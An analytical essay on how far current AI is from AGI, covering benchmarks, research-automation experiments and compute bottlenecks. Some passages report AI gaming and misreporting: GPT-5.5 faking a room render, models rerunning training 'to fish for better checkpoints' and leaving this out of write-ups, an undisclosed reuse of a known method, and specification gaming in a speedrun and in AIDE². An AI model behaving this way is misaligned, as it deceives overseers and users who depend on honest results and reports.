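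Even in AI companies, real work seems to be much harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses extrapolated rather than measured horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more ways than messiness. Still, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

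As a rough calculation, suppose AGI needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 50 times a 40-hour week, or between five and six doublings. The table gives the wait at METR's newest doubling time and at its 2019–2025 average, with and without Naam's factor of 33.

| Horizon that AGI needs | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working year, on METR's kind of task | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
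| Ten working years, on METR's kind of task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| One working year, on real work | 3.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten working years, on real work | 4.2 years | 7.5 years |

If the factor of 33 stays the same, it adds only five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the newest pace. It would add more if it kept growing, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

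The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, interpreted growth of about tenfold a year as a sign that AGI was perhaps three years away. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

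Code that passes automatic tests may still be code that nobody wants to keep. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's change. The coding company had more than 20 open-source developers build problems from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders combine hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. Cognition launched a second version in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. The problems are deliberately hard, so maintainers would probably accept more than half of AI's everyday changes.

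### Paid remote work

Scores are lower outside software. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the projects at more than 6,000 hours of professional work in total, an average of 25 hours each. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

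The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the figure had reached about 16% by July 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* ranks Claude Fable 5 first, with roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate rose sixfold in nine months, and another such rise would bring it close to 100%, but the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones AI can already do.

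Time horizons don't work on this test, because AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The length of a task predicts how hard it is for AI well within programming, but apparently not across remote work in general. AGI has to cover all of these fields, so it's risky to use METR's trend to predict when it will arrive.

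Automatic scoring can also make the gap look smaller than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and the 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was crude and misshapen. An AI judge that can't operate the design software properly may never open the 3D model to check it.

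A high score on such tests wouldn't amount to full automation either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the test projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while a job includes finding out what needs doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of capability.

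### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

AI's abilities are so uneven that a single number for the gap between useful AI and AGI can leave out most of what matters. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The same month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humanity's First Exam* that several leading models fail when asked to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture.

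Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions, divided into 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They also calculated how often each model would answer all four questions in a group correctly, four times each. By that measure, the top five averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not in the top five, dropped from 91% to 63%.

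Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, usually by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Longer reasoning hardly reduced these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

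The results are less damning than the exam's name suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Four people who tried one question from each group were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. If mistakes were random, a person that accurate would get all 16 answers in a group right only about a fifth of the time.

The better evidence of unevenness is that people and models fail at different things. People did best on pictures and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, while models did the opposite. An employer can safely assume that a mathematician can count mugs, but nobody can safely infer one of a model's abilities from another in this way.

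Small error rates matter most in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step to about a tenth. But this weakness may not last. Claude Fable's strict score on the visual questions doubled from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

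### Where AGI begins

Whether a mistake like miscounting mugs rules out AGI depends on the definition. Each of the 11 best models could solve at least one problem in every group of the exam, so they meet a definition that requires only the ability to do each kind of task. If AGI has to be as dependable as a careful adult, they may still have some way to go.

Two founders of DeepMind define AGI very differently. Demis Hassabis reserves the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Very few people could pass Hassabis's test, so a system could easily meet Legg's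 definition and still fail that test.

Hassabis and Legg differ less in their forecasts than in their definitions of AGI. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Digg reported in November that Legg gave Minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both are right, perhaps a year or two separates AI with ordinary human competence from AI with Einstein's. That would leave little time for AI to speed up the remaining progress, although that progress would have to be extraordinarily fast. Both forecasts are personal judgements by leaders of a company trying to build AGI, and they don't settle how large the gap is.

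Until AGI arrives, the evidence can only set a minimum for the gap. If AI passed the economic threshold at the end of 2024, the gap is at least about two years, since AGI has not yet arrived. At twelvefold growth a year, that is at least a 140-fold increase in effective compute. This doesn't necessarily rule out the tenfold gap at the bottom of Davidson's range, because Davidson starts counting when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and it may not have reached that point yet.

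No test can set a maximum in the same way. If AI passed every existing test tomorrow, AGI might have arrived, or people might soon find a new kind of failure. *Humanity's First Exam* grew out of mistakes that users posted on social media after companies released models that did very well on harder tests.

### Signs of a short gap or a long one

If the gap is short, AI would progress quickly on work that nobody designed as a test for it. If time horizons inside OpenAI and Google began doubling every four months or less, or the success rate on freelance projects passed 50% within a year, today's low scores would be weak evidence of a long gap. Strong performance in new fields without special training would be even better evidence of a short one, because companies wouldn't have to close the gap one field at a time.

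Tasks that require judgement are especially informative, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. METR included some of these tasks in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If models clear that bar easily by late 2027, it will be harder to argue that judgement requires an insight researchers don't yet have.

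Failures that persist through several generations of models would suggest that AGI is still far beyond useful AI. If effective compute rose another hundredfold and AI still couldn't learn an unfamiliar job by doing it, more compute would seem unlikely to solve the problem. Another sign would be a widening difference between performance on tests and on real work, for example if models finished year-long software tasks while their success rate on freelance projects stalled at 30% or 40%. The slower growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon could be the start of this divergence, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell.

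## Whether AI can do the research that matters

AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these make up only part of AI research. Suppose a team wants its models to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Somebody first has to decide that this problem is worth working on. The team then designs an experiment, such as training two small models on different data, writes the code and runs it. Afterward, the researchers have to judge whether the difference between the models is real or just luck, and decide whether to carry on, change the method or give up.

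A computer can check within seconds whether code runs, but finding out whether a research problem was worth choosing may take months. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Tests since then have mostly supported this.

### Writing and running the code

The best-known controlled trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

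The slowdown result is now out of date, since the trial's participants used early tools and knew their code extremely well. But the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, which is a reason for caution when staff at AI companies report that it makes them more productive.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. Selection was a bigger problem. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit by an unknown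 amount. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Working without AI has since become unusual. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that most people he met at leading laboratories coded entirely through AI (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). Another trial of the same kind would be difficult to run because the people whose productivity matters most no longer want to be in the group that works without AI.

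There is more direct evidence that AI can do the engineering in a research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two complete projects to carry out. The agents fixed problems with rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that was running them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

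### Choosing experiments for a set problem

Once AI can write and run the code, progress depends more on which experiments it chooses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight problems typical of AI research, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them private so that no model could have seen the solutions.

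The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model interprets them and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each problem. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same budget, but they had to design and interpret the experiments without AI. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison:

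compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.4. At 2.3, it could match 40 hours of the best expert's experiments in about 17. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

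The quality of the models' final solutions improved much more slowly. The leading models' scores, which measure how far they beat a naive solution after the full 40 hours, took 14.6 months to double, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because extra experiments usually bring smaller and smaller gains. If doubling the chip time raises a score by 5%, for example, a model that is 2.3 times as efficient finishes only about 6% ahead. That efficiency is valuable to a company short of chips, but it doesn't mean the model finds much better solutions.

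The problems were also tidier than most research, because the model received a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their own scores.

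Models seem to be weaker at interpreting results than at choosing experiments. The strongest human experts started by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also aren't especially good at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the highest that random variation allows. At the recent rate of improvement, models would not get 90% of the way from the naive guess to that limit until about 2030.

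There is some evidence that AI can judge which experiments are worth running before seeing any results. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent proposes and ranks five cheap experiments, and a separate agent then tries to run them all. The proposing agent was better than chance at ranking first the experiment that auditors valued most. Beating chance is a low bar, though, and teams of agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

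The AI Futures Project's forecasting model depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves, which its builders previously had to guess. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess with the rate they measured using TasteVal and kept Daniel Kokotajlo's other inputs. This raised the model's chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, but TasteVal measures only how well AI chooses experiments.

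### Inventing a method

Jaffe and Sherburn also used Claude Fable 5 to sort 540 of the models' solutions by how novel they were. Weaker attempts mostly tuned known recipes, while stronger ones mostly combined published techniques. A few changed the structure of an existing technique, but none contained a genuinely new component. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts found no inventions either.

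But the human experts didn't invent anything. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. A set problem with forty hours of chip time may not require invention, so TasteVal can't show that AI is worse at inventing than people.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of a direct test of invention, in which Epoch AI asked models to find a new training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a failing program gets little feedback beyond the fact that it failed. With the published method, the model also reads the error message. The training process compares what the model would write after reading the message with what it wrote before, and trains the model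 to write the better version without the message.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and some of the gain came from lucky reruns. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

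Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. A person would therefore have to check all of the work, which would use up part of the time AI was supposed to save.

The models also struggled to implement a known method. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding it, but didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short of it when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

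However, the test sets a hard standard because Epoch AI chose a human project that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. The test also covers only one invention. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the model's result may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from their models.

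AI does better when it can try many ideas and keep whatever raises a score. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated search that found a training method scoring 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. Beating a standard method is easier than matching the best recent human idea, but a company could still use the improvement.

AI also shows early signs of making deeper changes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares how well three models can make a small image classifier train faster. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains from shortening the training schedule, and couldn't add any new ideas to the best existing solution. Claude Fable could, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules.

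### Whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents do research without being given a score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

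The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question they had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for experiments. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impenetrable, but thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

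The agents went wrong mostly in deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left but never tried a seventh. Instead it wrote a paper concluding that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, an inference one reviewer called "a huge leap".

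Criticism didn't lead the agents to fix the problems in their research. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

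AI's ability to spot these faults might be useful in training if developers could reward models for research that AI reviewers rate highly. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers could have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, although the agents didn't use all the time they had. Several core team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. But the team published its logs and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own software. Sol found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose.

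A newer test supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine-learning research problems for which agents must develop their own experiments and measures of success. Each agent gets 12 hours and access to powerful chips. All five models tested in November fell below the target.

### AI that improves the tools for building AI

The feedback loop can begin before AI is able to write good papers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, it slightly sped up the training of their successors.

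The 23% becomes 1% because the kernel takes up only about a twentieth of the training time. Companies' training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a 1% saving equals less than three days of growth. Hundreds of such savings could add up, but each does almost nothing to speed up the next.

OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of Luna, a smaller model, and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol did this work from a fairly vague prompt. This is a real case of AI building AI, but because Luna is the smaller model, it doesn't show that Sol could train a model better than itself. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

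The AI company Weco tried to automate the process of improving an AI that does research. Its 2026 system, AIDE², has two loops. The inner loop runs experiments, and the outer loop rewrites the inner loop's tools and instructions. The outer loop tries each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the ones that raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues list AIDE² among the cases where AI has beaten expert human performance on a task with a clear score. Weco also used hidden tests. These are important because a system can raise a visible score without getting any better, and AIDE² did try to game its score.

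A better score means that the inner loop has become better at running experiments, but not necessarily at the outer loop's job of improving an AI researcher. To test for that, Weco would have to put the improved version in charge of the outer loop and see whether it made faster progress than the original on the same budget. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel leaves the same question open, because cheaper training doesn't by itself make a model better at finding the next improvement.

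The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to an answer. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and later versions are built from the agents that do well on programming tests. In one comparison, final scores were lower when only the original agent could make the changes than when improved agents made them. So the agents became somewhat better at improving agents. But the language model inside them and parts of the search process stayed the same, which limits how far this self-improvement can go.

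When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around their research agents, it had little success. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems. An agent can improve a tool much more easily when it has a quick and reliable score than when it has to work out why a week of research failed.

### Why good experiments and weak invention can go together

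These results seem to conflict partly because they come from different models. TasteVal's best result came from Claude Opus 5.5, while the two rejected papers came from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 0.84 on TasteVal. The older model was slightly less efficient than the best experts even on set problems, so its failure on open ones is less surprising.

The tests also left different amounts of work to the AI. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied a problem, a score and a competent coder. Epoch AI supplied a problem and a score but asked for something new. Kirgis and colleagues supplied only a question. AI did worse when people supplied less, as one would expect if it is good at searching for improvements but poor at judging what is worth searching for.

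Scores are a good guide for choosing among variations on known methods, because a better variation usually scores better right away. New methods often score worse at first, until somebody finds the right settings or fixes a mistake in the code, so a researcher has to judge whether the idea or the test is at fault. Because its first attempts went badly, Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that did work. The agents working on whole projects also dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick, weak tests. Systems like these could be good at picking the next experiment and still abandon the ideas that would have mattered most.

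This weakness might not slow AI progress much. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving well-defined scores. Most of the human experts' solutions in TasteVal combined published techniques, and a company could make a lot of progress by automating that kind of work. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes AI's contribution as a series of S-curves, one for each kind of work. Progress is rapid when AI first becomes able to do the work, then levels off as the easy gains run out. On this view, choosing experiments may now be on the steep part of its curve, while invention has hardly started.

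If people still have to do the inventing, their work limits everything else. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the effect on the feedback loop by putting the rate of improvement in taste they measured with TasteVal into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that rate, software progress would become self-sustaining under most of that paper's assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

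### A test that would settle the matter

The most convincing test would take place inside a leading AI company. The company would collect several dozen open questions about how to improve its next model and randomly assign half to human teams and half to AI. Both would have the same chips and deadline, and neither would have a score to improve. The human teams could use AI for coding, as they do now. Judges who didn't know who had done the work would choose which results to try at full scale, and the company would measure success by how much those results improved a full-sized model. In a second version, AI and people would also choose the questions.

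Outside researchers could run a cheaper version with unpublished papers, as long as they added human teams with the same budget and judges who didn't know who had done which work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, and Epoch AI plans to repeat its test with other inventions.

Testing whether each improvement helps AI make the next would take several rounds, all with the same amount of compute. The AI from each round would use its own discoveries to carry out the next. If the second and third rounds improved the model by at least as large a percentage as the first, in no more time, AI would be getting better at improving AI at least as fast as the problems were getting harder. If AI matched people on questions it was given but fell well behind when it had to choose its own, companies would still get faster research, but the pace would depend on how quickly their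 people could supply good questions. If it matched them on both, human judgement would no longer limit research, and the next limit would probably be the supply of chips.

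## Whether computing power limits automated researchers

To find out whether a new training method improves a language model, a researcher has to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare them, which takes chips. AI that does the thinking and coding produces more ideas to test but doesn't add chips for testing them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats shortages of experiment, inference and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

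Small tests need little computing power, but their results can be misleading. Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses two breakthroughs that help only at large scale: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and "mixture of experts", in which only part of a model works on each word. A team that tried either on a tiny model might have dropped it.

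Suppose a company has as much compute for research as its largest training run uses. It can run one full-sized test, or a thousand tests at a thousandth of the size. If only large tests are informative, a million automated researchers would have to share very few of them.

### A formula with two inputs

The simplest way to combine the two inputs is to multiply them:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

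These weights come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses them to estimate how AI affects a whole company's research (Kwa, 2026). Ten times the labour here means that every researcher works ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55). With labour fixed, ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times. Compute has recently tripled every year, which by Kwa's calculation multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. This growth makes it hard to attribute any one company's faster progress to AI, and people already dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from compute.

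The weights are uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's weight at about two-thirds, based on an estimate that OpenAI spends roughly that share of its research money on compute rather than staff. Ten times the labour with the same compute would then give only about 2.2 times the progress.

The weight on labour also changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. When research needs only labour, progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above one. Under this formula, with experiment compute fixed, *r* times labour's weight must exceed one. So *r* must be above 1.8 with Greenblatt's weights and above three with Ho and Whitfill's. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the highest of these is above 1.8, and none is above three.

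### When labour can't replace chips

The multiplied formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, so extra labour always helps. If the elasticity is instead zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both. In that case, if compute is already the scarcer input, ten times the labour would not allow any more experiments.

Published models treat experiment compute very differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it alone drives better algorithms, partly to keep the model simple. Tadepalli leaves it out, so his simulations, 49% of which produce a software intelligence explosion, don't account for this bottleneck.

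In between, more labour helps only up to a ceiling. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
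| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett's sceptical case used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from US manufacturing. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, finds this implausible because it implies that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast. He expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and one, partly because studies of factories measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas automated researchers could also become cleverer and faster. He thinks compute would then hold back an explosion only in its late stages. But a company with millions of AI researchers might reach 1,000 times the labour early on, and at that level the table shows progress three times as fast with an elasticity of one as with 0.83.

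A thought experiment also suggests that computing power doesn't tightly limit how much automated researchers could speed up progress. Most people would expect a company with OpenAI's chips to progress much more slowly than OpenAI if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would be odd if faster and better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of today's staff. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Eli Lifland apply this reasoning to a company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher and thinks 50 times as fast. Their best guess is that it would progress about 20 times as fast as a normal company.

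Davidson points out that the comparison has a weakness, because the slow-thinking staff would have more chips than they could use, while real researchers keep asking for more. That suggests today's companies are closer to being limited by chips, so adding labour now might help less than the same increase did before.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Company records offer a way to estimate the elasticity. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company will buy many more chips per researcher. If they can't, the ratio will hardly change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted the equation

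ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each company. The slope, σ, is the elasticity. It came out at 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other very easily, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

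Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with research compute divided by training compute, which gives the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra labour adds almost nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

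The answers conflict because compute became much cheaper while experiments became more expensive. The price of a single calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as firms do when an input that gets cheaper can replace another. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a test at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on those tests, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

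Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year suggests a very different ratio, with the final training runs of released models using only about a tenth of research and development compute. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, putting it below the threshold of one needed for labour to keep raising progress without more chips.

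Researchers need to measure whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if such growth is necessary, but they call the evidence mixed.

### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each of their colleagues replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person, a 900-fold increase in research labour. In this scenario, the supply of chips for training and experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and there would be enough extra chips to run the copies. Forethought published their answers in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

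| Researcher | Normal progress → time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years → 2 years; 10 years → 4 to 5 years; 30 years → 10 years | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years → 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years → 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years → about 4 months; 10 years → 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years → 1 year; 10 years → 1 to 2 years | 3 to 10 times |

Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of 6.5 times if only the faster thinking counts, and 42 times if the full 900-fold increase counts. Most of the researchers' answers are below 6.5. They may have expected chips to limit progress more than the formula assumes. Some of their answers also cover decades of progress, during which ideas would become harder to find, and this could also explain the lower figures.

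Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Another said robotics needs data from the physical world, which thinking alone can't supply. The copies might also slow each other down, for instance by having to review one another's code. One researcher expected the company to get around the chip shortage by using some of its AI to earn money for more chips.

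Five people are a very small sample. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered before AI agents could do much research, so they had to imagine automated researchers unlike any colleagues they had worked with. Still, all five expected some gain, but nothing close to 900-fold.

### Doing more with the same chips

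The most direct way around a shortage of chips is to choose better experiments. The interviewed researchers' estimates of how much this would speed up experimental work ranged from 10% to fivefold. One thought competent people already choose nearly as well as the randomness in results allows. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI that picked more of them could help a lot. TasteVal has since provided some measured evidence for the more optimistic view, though only on small, well-defined problems.

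Avoiding wasted runs could help too. An AI that watched every experiment could stop the hopeless ones early and catch mistakes that ruin the results. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ran from 5% to fivefold. The gain would probably be smallest for the most expensive experiments, because researchers already use small trial runs to remove most bugs beforehand.

Another option is to run smaller experiments. Writing the code is much of the work, so AI coders would let researchers run many more of them. One interviewee expected this to speed up experiments tenfold, while another expected a 5% speedup. However, the results may not carry over to larger models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

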